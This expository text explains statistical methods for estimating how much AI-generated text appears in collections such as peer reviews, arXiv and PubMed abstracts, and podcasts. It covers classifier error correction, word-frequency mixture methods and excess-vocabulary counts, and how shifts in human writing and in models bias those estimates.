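The largest possible gap between a classifier's flag rates for AI and human text depends on the documents. Giving the classifier more of each text can widen this gap but not narrow it, while paraphrasing AI text to resemble human writing narrows it. If the two kinds of text became statistically identical, the gap would be zero and no survey could estimate prevalence from the text alone. A narrow gap only makes the estimate less precise. A classifier with a gap of 20 points would be useless for judging whether a student used AI, but it could still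 give a good estimate for a large collection if researchers knew its error rates very precisely.

Researchers can also use average scores instead of a threshold. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) does this with Fast-DetectGPT. If AI posts score 2 points higher than human ones on average, and a community's average score rises by 0.2, the AI share has risen by 10 percentage points. The difference between the human and AI averages replaces $S-F$ in the calculation, so the same problem arises if it is small or wrong.

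### Adding a second classifier

Suppose two classifiers each have a false-positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 80%, and their errors are independent. This means that a human document wrongly flagged by one is no more likely to be flagged by the other, and an AI document missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the other. Researchers can combine the classifiers in two ways.

| Document counts as flagged if | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Gap |
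|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone flags it | 2% | 80% | 78 points |
| Both flag it | 0.04% | 64% | 64 points |
| Either flags it | 4% | 96% | 92 points |

Requiring both classifiers to flag a document is better for picking out documents that are almost certainly AI-written. For a corrected estimate of prevalence, counting documents that either classifier flags is usually better, because it leaves a wider gap between the flag rates for AI-written and human-written text.

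A second classifier can also help measure sensitivity in the collection itself, without a separate set of AI documents. Suppose there are no false positives. Classifier A flags 16% of documents, classifier B flags 10%, and both flag the same 8%. B therefore caught half of the AI documents that A found. If the two classifiers' misses are independent, B also catches half of all the AI documents, so its 10% implies a prevalence of 20%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population: they mark some animals and count how many turn up in a later catch.

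With false positives, the calculation becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{(f_A-F_A)(f_B-F_B)}{f_{AB}-f_A f_B}$$

where $f_{AB}$ is the share of documents flagged by both. Brooks and colleagues' study of new Wikipedia articles has all the numbers needed. GPTZero flagged 156 of the 2,909 new articles, Binoculars flagged 96, and both flagged 45. Using the rates measured on old articles, the formula gives a prevalence of about 6%, compared with 4.0% from subtracting GPTZero's false-positive rate. It also implies that GPTZero caught about two-thirds of the AI articles and Binoculars a little over a third. With only 45 articles flagged by both, chance error alone leaves a range of roughly 4% to 9%.

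The weak point is the assumption that the classifiers err independently. False positives from Open Pangram and Binoculars were independent on old webpages, but Visokay and colleagues found that the two classifiers tend to miss the same AI texts. The correlation between their misses was 0.27 on the RAID test set and 0.18 on AITDNA, the set of essays that people and models wrote together. This is to be expected, because AI text that closely resembles human writing is hard for any classifier to detect.

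If the two classifiers tend to miss the same documents, the estimate will be too low. In the example with a prevalence of 20%, a correlation of 0.27 between their misses would raise the share flagged by both from 8% to 9.1%. B would then seem to catch 57% of AI documents instead of 50%, and the estimate would fall to 17.6%. Visokay and colleagues assume independent errors in their statistical model for the web, and acknowledge that it therefore tends to underestimate the amount of AI text.

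Two classifiers from the same company are likely to share more mistakes than two from different companies. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the RAID texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. If their misses were independent, the two figures would be about equal. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimates because treating it as independent would have counted the same evidence twice and made the results look more certain than they were.

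### Peer reviews at a machine-learning conference

In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used subtraction to estimate how many peer reviews were written with AI assistance. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Reviewers for the 2023 conference finished before ChatGPT's launch, so the team could measure false positives on six years of reviews. They ran the same version of GPTZero on every year's reviews and flagged any review that it gave less than a 50% chance of being fully human-written.

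| Conference year | Reviews | Flagged | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,921 | 57 | 2.0% |
| 2019 | 4,734 | 95 | 2.0% |
| 2020 | 7,783 | 123 | 1.6% |
| 2021 | 11,488 | 216 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 13,161 | 164 | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 18,575 | 176 | 0.9% |
| 2024 | 28,028 | 4,887 | 17.4% |

The team reported an average false-positive rate of 1.7% and, after subtracting it, estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. The choice of baseline makes little difference. Pooling all 58,662 older reviews gives a false-positive rate of 1.4% and an estimate of 16.0%, and using only the 2023 reviews gives an estimate of 16.5%. GPTZero's chief technology officer told the team that the company had not trained the classifier on the old reviews, which removes one reason to think that the measured false-positive rate was too low.

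Sensitivity matters much more, and the team did not estimate it. With the pooled baseline, prevalence would be 17% if GPTZero flagged 95% of AI-assisted reviews, 20% if it flagged 80%, and 33% if it flagged half. The 17% figure might be right if most reviewers had ChatGPT write the whole review. But if most wrote their own and asked a model to improve it, GPTZero could easily have missed half. In Karr and colleagues' later test, it missed more than half of the older abstracts that a model had rewritten.

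The team also tried stricter thresholds. When they flagged only reviews that GPTZero gave less than a 5% chance of being human-written, the estimate fell to just over 7%. This is consistent with the 15.8%, because both are lower bounds and a stricter threshold misses more AI text. If the team had measured sensitivity at each threshold and used it to correct the estimates, they should have roughly agreed. A large disagreement would have shown that some of the error rates were wrong.

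Of the papers submitted in 2024, 49.4% received at least one flagged review. That figure is not corrected for false positives, and it needs a separate baseline because papers had nearly four reviews each. With a false-positive rate of 1.6% per review, about 6% of papers would get at least one false flag.

Russo Latona and colleagues also found that scores in flagged reviews were on average 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. To see whether flagged reviews affected decisions, they matched papers with exactly one flagged review to similar papers that had no flagged reviews and the same scores from their other reviewers. Papers with a flagged review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. But reviewers who use AI may be more generous anyway, so the AI assistance may not be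 the cause.

Pangram later screened all 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, Pangram labelled 21% as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. These are flagged shares from a different classifier, so comparing them with the 15.8% would not reliably measure growth.

### Review papers on arXiv

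In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, citing the amount of AI-generated text as a reason. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) checked whether AI text was more common in review papers (which they defined to include surveys and position papers). They mostly scored titles and abstracts, using Pangram and a word-frequency method called Alpha, which estimates the AI share of a whole group of papers from the adjectives in them.

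Pangram flagged none of the computer science papers they sampled from 2020 to 2022, so they left its results uncorrected. Alpha did much worse. It estimated that 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers from those years were AI-written. Elazar and Antoniak treated these figures as false-positive rates and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to each group separately. They assumed that Alpha missed nothing, so $S=1$ and the correction becomes

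$$p=\frac{f-F}{1-F}$$

This gives nearly the same answer as subtraction (10.2% instead of 10% in the earlier example), and is also a lower bound if the method misses some AI text.

| Computer science papers | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review papers, Alpha (corrected) | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Other papers, Alpha (corrected) | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Review papers, Pangram (uncorrected) | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, Pangram (uncorrected) | 2.7% | 23.3% |

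Alpha's raw estimates for 2025, worked out from the corrected figures, must have been about 38% for review papers and 20% for other papers. False positives account for nearly half of that 17-point difference, and correcting each group with its own false-positive rate reduces it to 9 points.

Pangram's results support the conclusion that AI text is more common in review papers, but the size of the difference is uncertain. To save money, Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on only 100 papers a month in each field. About 8% of computer science papers in 2025 were reviews, so the figure of 43.3% is probably based on around 95 papers and has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Pangram's figures also rise more than Alpha's, from below them in 2023 to above them in 2025, so Alpha's false positives cannot be the only reason the two methods differ. At least one method's error rates may have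 changed over time.

Computer science review papers are flagged at a higher rate than other papers in the field, but most flagged papers are not reviews because there are far fewer reviews. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that arXiv received about 12,000 review papers and 142,000 other papers in computer science in 2025. Applying Pangram's rates to those figures gives about 5,300 flagged reviews and 33,000 other flagged papers. Their own totals are lower, at 4,783 and 26,801, and don't quite match the percentages they report. With either set of totals, the other flagged papers outnumber the flagged reviews by about six to one.

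The survey counted mostly abstracts, so even after correcting for classifier errors, the estimate mostly describes abstracts rather than whole papers. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58% of the full texts. Many authors had apparently used a language model for the abstract but written most of the paper themselves.

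## Estimating the AI share from word frequencies, without judging single documents

Language models use some words much more often than people do, so researchers can estimate the AI share of a collection from how common those words are in it, without classifying each document. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this for peer reviews at machine-learning conferences, including ICLR. In the first ICLR reviews after ChatGPT's launch, "commendable" was about 10 times as common as before, "intricate" 11 times and "meticulous" 35 times.

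### The mixture method step by step

The method needs a sample of human text and a matching sample of AI text. For the human sample, Liang and colleagues took about 40,000 reviews from ICLR 2018 to 2022. For the AI sample, they gave GPT-4 the text of papers and reviewing instructions, and had it write reviews.

For each word $t$, they then counted the share of human sentences that contain it, $p(t)$, and the share of AI sentences that contain it, $q(t)$. From these they calculated how probable a sentence $x$ would be in human text, on the simplifying assumption that words occur independently of one another:

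$$P(x)=\prod_{t\in x}p(t)\times\prod_{t\notin x}\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr)$$

The first product covers the words in the sentence, and the second covers the words not in it. Replacing $p(t)$ with $q(t)$ gives $Q(x)$, the probability of the same sentence in AI text.

If language models wrote a share $a$ of the sentences in a collection, the chance of drawing the sentence $x$ from it is $(1-a)P(x)+aQ(x)$. The log-likelihood of all $n$ sentences in the collection is then

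$$\mathcal{L}(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl((1-a)P(x_i)+aQ(x_i)\bigr)$$

The estimate is the value of $a$ that maximizes this sum, which is the AI share that best fits the sentences in the collection.

Suppose the method tracked only two words, one found in 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, and the other in 2% and 6%. A sentence with both words would be 30 times as probable in AI text as in human text, so it would raise the estimate a lot. A sentence with neither would be about 1.15 times as probable in human text, so it would lower the estimate slightly. Most sentences would contain neither word, and the estimate would be the AI share at which their many small downward effects balance the few large upward ones.

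Liang and colleagues tracked only adjectives, because these gave more stable estimates than adverbs, verbs, nouns or the full vocabulary. On a test collection that was 25% AI text, for example, the estimate was 23.3% with adjectives and 19.9% with adverbs. They also removed technical terms that appeared as author-listed keywords, which makes a new research topic less likely to be mistaken for AI use.

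### A one-word example

With a single word, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, and now occurs in 2.8% of the sentences in a collection. The AI share has to satisfy

$$0.01(1-a)+0.10a=0.028$$

which gives

$$a=\frac{0.028-0.01}{0.10-0.01}=0.20$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again, with the word as a classifier that flags every sentence containing it. Its false-positive rate is 1% and its sensitivity is 10%.

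It would be a poor classifier of single sentences. It misses 90% of AI sentences, and people wrote 29% of the sentences it flags in this collection. It flags AI sentences only 9 percentage points more often than human ones, so a precise estimate takes a lot of text. With 10,000 sentences, the margin of sampling error is ±3.6 percentage points, and with 500,000 it is ±0.5. Tracking hundreds of adjectives at once makes the estimate more precise for the same amount of text.

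### Tests on mixtures of known composition

To check the method, Liang and colleagues mixed AI reviews, in known proportions, with human reviews that they had kept out of the reference sample. The human reviews all predated ChatGPT's launch and came from ICLR, NeurIPS (another machine-learning conference) and CoRL (a robotics conference). The table shows the estimated AI share for these mixtures.

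| True AI share | ICLR 2023 | NeurIPS 2022 | CoRL 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 19.1% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

No estimate was off by more than 2.4 percentage points, even though the word frequencies came only from ICLR. The estimate is about 2% when there is no AI text, and slightly too low for the highest shares. A researcher can correct for these errors by finding the estimate in the table and using the true share it corresponds to. For NeurIPS reviews, an estimate of 11.0% becomes 10%.

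The team also trained an ordinary classifier on the same reviews, using the language model BERT. When the true share was 25%, it flagged 18.8% of sentences in the ICLR mixture and 13.8% in the NeurIPS one. Comparing these raw shares with the mixture estimates is not a fair comparison, since the Rogan-Gladen correction would fix the ICLR figure. But correcting the NeurIPS figure with the classifier's ICLR error rates would still give only about 18%. The word frequencies therefore carried over better from one conference to another. The classifier also took over 10 million times more computation.

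### Peer reviews before and after ChatGPT

The team then estimated the AI share of real reviews.

| Reviews for | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% (2023) | 10.6% (2024) |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% (2022) | 9.1% (2023) |
| CoRL | 2.4% (2022) | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% (2023) |
| Nature portfolio journals | 1.0% (2022) | 1.6% (2023) |

After correction using the known mixtures, the later figures are about 10% for ICLR, 8% for NeurIPS and 5% for CoRL. The estimate is highest for EMNLP, a language-processing conference whose reviewers probably knew about language models before most people did.

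For the Nature journals, the team calculated separate word frequencies and reported no significant rise. The estimated AI share increased from 1.0% to 1.6%, which is more than chance alone would produce, but the method had also estimated 1.0% for a Nature test set that contained no AI text. An error of that size could easily hide a real change of 0.6 points or produce a false one, so these reviews may contain a little AI text or none.

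Proofreading can't explain the increases at the conferences. When the team had ChatGPT correct the spelling and grammar of older human reviews, the estimates rose by only 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points. To imitate reviewers who make notes and ask a model to write them up, the team condensed human reviews into outlines, had a model expand these into full reviews, and mixed the expanded reviews with human ones. Mixtures with 10% expanded reviews produced estimates of 9.8% to 10.6%. The method therefore counts reviews that a model wrote from a person's notes as AI text, so the estimates don't show that reviewers let ChatGPT form their opinions.

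These estimates are shares of sentences. The 10.6% estimate for ICLR is consistent with Russo Latona and colleagues' lower bound of 15.8% of reviews if many reviewers used a model for only part of a review.

The method can also compare groups of reviews without identifying anyone as an AI user. At ICLR 2024, the estimated AI share was 11.3% for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline and 8.8% for earlier ones. It was 13.3% for reviewers who never replied to the authors and 3.6% for those who replied at least four times. But less engaged reviewers may also choose different adjectives when they write without AI, which could explain part of the difference. Making the same comparison on reviews from before ChatGPT would show how much.

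### Scientific papers

Liang's group next applied the method to 1,121,912 scientific papers from January 2020 to September 2024, in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. AI use grew fastest in computer science, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, which also extends the method to press releases, consumer complaints and job postings. For September 2024, the group estimated the AI share at 23% for abstracts and 20% for introductions of computer science papers on arXiv, compared with 9% for both abstracts and introductions in Nature portfolio journals. These estimates are listed in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026).

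*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) suggests that closer editing and tougher competition for space may discourage AI use in the Nature journals. Timing probably contributes too, because journal articles usually spend months in review and so were written earlier than preprints posted on the same day.

The estimate depends heavily on the sample of AI text. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that, using this kind of method, Liang's group estimated the AI share of computer science abstracts in early 2024 at 18%, while another team estimated it at 35%. The two teams had used different models and prompts to produce their AI text. Liang and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale in their peer-review study. When they took their AI word frequencies from GPT-3.5 and tested them on ICLR reviews of which GPT-4 had written 10%, they got an estimate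 of 14.7%.

The estimate also depends on the sample of human text. In Elazar and Antoniak's study, the word-frequency method wrongly estimated much more AI text in old review papers than in other old papers, evidently because review papers contain more of the adjectives that the method associates with AI.

### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, do without an AI sample by comparing each word's frequency with its frequency in earlier years. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths, which compare deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

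Researchers collected 14.4 million English abstracts from 2010 to mid-2024 from PubMed, a library of biomedical research. For each word, they projected the share of abstracts containing it in 2024 by extending a straight line through its shares in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as projected. "Potential" is more useful for estimating AI use because it is much more common, and its share was 4.5 percentage points above the projection. If language models caused the whole excess, they must have helped with at least 4.5% of abstracts that year.

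Like subtracting a false-positive rate without correcting for misses, this gives a lower bound. To raise the bound, the team counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 222 rarer words gave an excess of 11.1 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "additionally", gave 11.0. This agreement makes it unlikely that the result is due to the choice of words, but both sets can miss the same AI-edited abstracts. The published version of the study covers more of 2024 and gives a lower bound of 13.5%.

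New research topics also change which words people use. Kobak and colleagues found 189 words whose use rose unusually sharply in 2021, but almost all of them, such as "respiratory", related to the pandemic. They found 382 such words in the first half of 2024, nearly all of them style words. Two-thirds of these style words were verbs, whereas most of the words from earlier years were nouns. The team used only style words in their estimates.

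The excess also varied by country, from 4 points or less in the United Kingdom and Australia to more than 15 in China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues warn that native English speakers might use AI just as often but be better at noticing and removing the words it overuses. The method would then detect less of their AI use.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, tried to estimate the true share more closely. They treated a word as a classifier that flags every document containing it, so $f$ is the share of documents that contain the word. They used the share projected to contain it as the false-positive rate $F$. The sensitivity $S$ is unknown, so they set it to 1, as Elazar and Antoniak did, and got a lower bound of $(f-F)/(1-F)$ on the AI share.

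In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of the biomedical abstracts studied, compared with a projected 33%. The difference is 17 percentage points. Dividing it by the 67% of abstracts projected not to contain the word (0.17/0.67) gives an estimated AI share of at least 25%.

The bound gets closer to the truth as $S$ approaches 1, so the team looked for sets of words large enough that almost every AI-assisted document would contain at least one of the words. They tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with large standard errors, and took the highest remaining bound as their estimate. For papers published in December 2025, the estimate was 68% for abstracts and 89% for full texts.

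The 89% is the share of papers with signs of AI use anywhere in the main text, not the share of words written by models. For random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

These higher estimates depend much more on the projection. One of the team's larger word sets already matched 83% of full papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. Their estimate of 68% AI use for all of 2025 implies that about 84% of papers would have matched without AI. If the true figure were 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. The team recovered the true share to within 2 points in simulated data, but they treated the human word frequencies as known, so this didn't test the projection.

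Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, tested projections by applying them to years before ChatGPT, when there should have been no excess. The false excess was at most 2.2 points for the single words used in the estimates and 2.9 points for sets of words. It is equivalent to a classifier's baseline on text from before ChatGPT. Lee also chose the words using half of the journals and measured them in the other half, because words picked for a large increase tend to show a smaller one in new data.

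The Korean results depended heavily on the formula. For abstracts from 2026, the simple excess for a set of words gave a lower bound of 33%, while the formula from Holzwarth and colleagues gave 72%. Lee also had language models write Korean abstracts and measured how often the marker words appeared in them. If authors used models in the same way, the AI share would be between 77% and 97%. All three methods suggest widespread use, but using the first method for one country and the second for another could produce a large difference that isn't real.

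### Marker words that lose their value

A word is useful for estimating the AI share only while it is much more common in AI text than in human text. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) analyzed 1.3 million arXiv abstracts and found that "delve" and "intricate" started to become less common around April 2024. In the few weeks before that, researchers had publicly identified such words as signs of ChatGPT, including Liang and colleagues in their peer-review study. "Significant", another word that ChatGPT overuses, kept becoming more common.

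Geng and Trotta think that authors kept using language models but began to remove the words best known as signs of AI writing. The decline had begun before May, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the new model that others had suggested as the cause. Writers probably leave "significant" in because it is too ordinary to arouse suspicion.

New models also change the vocabulary. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 older abstracts, and found that the newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". In real abstracts, "together" first became much less common and then quickly became more common, which matches the difference in how older and newer models use the word.

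Many other marker words have since declined. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that 30 of 80 such terms became less common in 2025. "Showcasing", for instance, fell from 5.4% to 3.8% of articles. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction. By 2024, 11 of 17 marker words had more than doubled in frequency, but by 2026 only six were at that level. Other changes in the papers' style did not reverse, so the decline in marker words is poor evidence that authors stopped using AI.

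When language models start using a word less often, growing AI use can look like a decline. In the one-word example, suppose the AI share doubles from 20% to 40%, while the word drops from 10% of AI sentences to 5%. The word then occurs in 2.6% of all sentences, down from 2.8%. A researcher who still assumes the old 10% would conclude that the AI share had fallen to 18%.

Human writing can change too. Lee mentions a study by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often suddenly became more common in podcasts and academic talks after its release. If people also pick up these words in their own writing, both methods will overestimate AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues expect this effect to be smaller and slower than that of direct AI editing, but a straight line fitted to the years up to 2022 still becomes less reliable each year.

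Geng and Trotta recommend using common words, including those that AI makes rarer, such as "is" and "are", because writers are less likely to notice and undo these changes. Geng and colleagues also replaced the single AI sample with samples from many models and prompts, and estimated a separate share for each. The share of text resembling GPT-3.5's rose and then fell, as expected if people moved to newer models. But the models write so similarly that the separate shares are less reliable than the total.

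### Reusing old word frequencies

Reusing existing reference samples saves the work of building new ones. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined whether reviewers who use AI are kinder to papers written with AI. To identify AI-assisted papers and reviews from 2024 and 2025, they used existing word frequencies from Liang's group. The human frequencies came from computer science abstracts published before November 2023, and the AI frequencies from paraphrases of those abstracts.

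That cut-off date falls almost a year after ChatGPT's launch, so some of the "human" abstracts may contain AI text. This would make the two samples more alike and lower the estimates. In the one-word example, if models had written 5% of the human sample, the word would occur in 1.45% of it instead of 1%, and the estimated AI share would be 16% instead of 20%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their AI sample may also lead them to miss text from models such as Claude and Gemini, though they expect the effect to be small because OpenAI's models were dominant at the time.

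A bigger concern is that they used word frequencies from abstracts to judge full papers and peer reviews, which are different kinds of writing. They also applied the method to single documents, labelling a text AI-assisted if its estimated AI share was above 15%. In a short review, a few adjectives could raise the estimate above 15% by chance.

At ICLR 2025, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers were above the cut-off, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI use is much more common in reviews. Some of that difference may come from the method. Noise affects short reviews more than long papers, and an author who used AI only for the abstract and introduction could easily stay under the 15% cut-off for the whole paper. ICLR's reviews from 2018 to 2022 are public, so applying the same word frequencies and cut-off to them would show how many human reviews the method wrongly labels as AI-assisted.

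## Telling a rise in AI use from other changes over time

Classifiers and word-frequency methods depend on human text from before ChatGPT's launch. Using that text to measure AI use in 2026 assumes that people still write in much the same way and that nothing else has changed the documents' scores.

### One observation and three unknowns

Before the launch, the flagged share $f_0$ is simply the false-positive rate $F_0$. After it, the flagged share depends on the new false-positive rate $F_1$, the sensitivity $S_1$ and the prevalence $p_1$. The rise in the flagged share is then

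$$f_1-f_0=(F_1-F_0)+p_1(S_1-F_1)$$

The first term is the change in the false-positive rate, and the second is the effect of AI text. Researchers observe only their sum. They can estimate $S_1$ by having current models write test documents, but they can't measure $F_1$ on the new documents without knowing which ones people wrote. A larger survey doesn't solve this identification problem, because different combinations of the three unknowns would produce the same flagged share.

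Pangram flagged 14.9% of research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Karr and colleagues declined to call the flagged abstracts false positives, because some authors may have used AI.

The flagged share can even fall when AI use has almost certainly risen. Park and colleagues found that the detector MAGE flagged 21.9% of the drafts sent to the editing company Wordvice from 2018 to 2022, but only 10.1% of those sent from 2023 to 2025. Customers may have sent different kinds of documents in the later period. They may also have started polishing their drafts with AI, which could lower MAGE's scores as human editing does. Human editing reduced the flagged share by 13 percentage points in the earlier period but only 3 in the later one, as we would expect if many of the later drafts were already polished.

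Researchers can still get a useful estimate if they can put limits on the error rates. Suppose a classifier flags 12% of new documents, and its false-positive rate is between 1% and 4% and its sensitivity between 60% and 90%. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives a prevalence between 9.3% and 18.6%. Visokay and colleagues' model of the web similarly allows error rates to shift after the pre-launch years and includes that uncertainty in its intervals.

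A change in the classifier's sensitivity can hide or exaggerate growth between two years after ChatGPT's launch, but it can't by itself push the share of flagged documents above the pre-launch baseline, because it only affects how many AI-written documents are flagged.

### How much the false-positive rate would have to change

A simple way to judge a rise in flagged documents is to calculate how much the false-positive rate would have to increase to explain all of it. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and flagged 2% of documents before ChatGPT's launch.

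| Flagged share after launch | False-positive rate that would explain the whole rise | Prevalence if the false-positive rate is still 2% | Prevalence if it is now 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% (6 times the old rate) | 12.8% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 5% (2.5 times) | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 3% | 3% (1.5 times) | 1.3% | 0% |

If the flagged share rises from 2% to 12%, the false-positive rate would have to grow sixfold to explain the rise without any AI use. For a rise to only 3%, it would have to grow by half. An error in the baseline could also explain the smaller rise. If researchers measured the 2% on 500 old documents, its margin of sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate could already have been 3%.

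GPTZero's false-positive rate on ICLR peer reviews ranged from 0.9% to 2.0% across the years before ChatGPT, so a rise from 2% to 3% could be ordinary variation. The rise in flagged admissions essays is much harder to explain this way. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's strict definition flagged 0.8% of applicants before ChatGPT and 56% in 2025. To produce that rise without an increase in AI use, the false-positive rate would have had to grow about seventyfold.

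### Changes in the documents or the classifier

New topics can raise the flagged share if a classifier or word list associates their vocabulary with AI-written text. The rise should then appear mostly in documents on those topics, and more in nouns and technical terms than in general style words. Timing can mislead because some topics became popular just as people started using ChatGPT. In podcasts, for example, "gpu", "python" and "vector" became more common between 2022 and 2024 as machine learning grew.

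New authors or document types can change the overall share of text flagged as AI-written even if the share for each group stays the same. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of news articles and 5% of product pages. If product pages grow from 20% to 60% of a collection, the false-positive rate rises from 1.8% to 3.4%. Word counts have the same weakness, and *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* warns that a raw shift in vocabulary combines changes in writing with changes in who writes.

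Longer texts can also raise the flagged share, because classifiers detect more of the AI text and wrongly flag more of the human text. But AI use may itself have made the texts longer. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Leppänen and colleagues of 3,582 people taking a free online course on AI ethics. After ChatGPT's release, answers to the same question became longer, with a sharp jump in March 2023, and covered different topics. If students were having ChatGPT write their answers, adjusting for length and topic would remove part of the effect researchers wanted to measure.

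New templates tend to produce sudden jumps in flagged text, concentrated on a few websites. Researchers can check for this by counting the sites that the extra flags come from.

When researchers switch to an updated classifier, their estimate of AI use can jump even if actual use hasn't changed. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested Pangram on abstracts written by GPT-5.4 when OpenAI released that model in March 2026. Pangram labelled only 34% of them AI-written or AI-assisted, though its maker reported that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Detection improved greatly with Pangram 3.3.2 in May. If GPT-5.4 had written a tenth of the abstracts in a collection, the older version would have flagged about 3.4% of them all, and a version that caught nearly everything would have flagged about 10%. Scoring all the documents with the newer version avoids this false rise.

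### How quickly human writing changes

Human writing also changes gradually for reasons unrelated to AI. To measure how this affects detectors, Ren and colleagues pretended that language models had become popular just after 2010. They built detectors using human-written arXiv abstracts from 2010 or earlier, then tested them on later abstracts up to 2020, when nearly all writing was still human.

| Method | Error on human text, 2010 | Error on human text, 2020 |
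|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency mixture method | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Trained classifier | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Adaptive classifier | 9.8% | 10.2% |

On human writing, the error is the share of sentences that the mixture method attributes to AI, or the share of the writing that a classifier flags.

The mixture method's error grew more than sixfold over ten years, so an increase that large is possible. If the error grew steadily, it rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year. At that pace, a 2026 estimate that relies on human text from 2022 would be off by about 5 points, which matters a great deal if the estimate is 10% but much less if it is 50%.

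The adaptive classifier learns what current human writing looks like without examples labelled as human. Ren and colleagues gave it abstracts known to be AI-written and an unlabelled mixture of human and AI abstracts from the year they were testing. The classifier repeatedly estimates the AI share of the mixture, sets aside the most AI-like texts in that proportion, and retrains on the rest as examples of human writing.

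The team also trained detectors on text from 2020 and ran them on abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The ordinary detectors' estimates of the increase in AI use were more than three times as large as the adaptive detector's. Ren and colleagues think the lower estimate is closer to the truth, and Pangram's estimate was similar to it. But the adaptive detector is worse at recognising AI text and might learn to treat lightly edited abstracts as human, so some of the gap could be AI use that it missed.

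### People who pick up the style of language models

If people's own writing starts to resemble ChatGPT's, a classifier's false-positive rate could rise after ChatGPT's launch even though it was stable for years before. Written text is poor evidence of this, because a person may have copied an unusual word straight from a chatbot. Researchers have therefore studied unscripted speech.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 1,326 episodes from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers from before and after 2022 for each podcast. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and 6 became less common. The reported average increase is equivalent to 23%, but this figure does not seem to account for the later transcripts containing roughly 6% more words. Adjusting for the extra words reduces the increase to about 16%, which is still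 more than chance would explain. Synonyms of these words showed no significant overall change.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous conversation. The researchers identified words that ChatGPT uses unusually often by having its models edit older human texts. For each word, they combined neutral words into a weighted average whose frequency had followed the same path before ChatGPT's launch, and used it to predict how common the word would have been without ChatGPT.

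Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than predicted, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT's models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. Some of the increases didn't last. In the six months to April 2026, "delve" was 15% below its predicted level, perhaps because people had learned to associate it with AI.

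The team also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, compared with 23% for words it had avoided. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about its vocabulary. This shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot without realising it, though the experiment tested them only minutes later.

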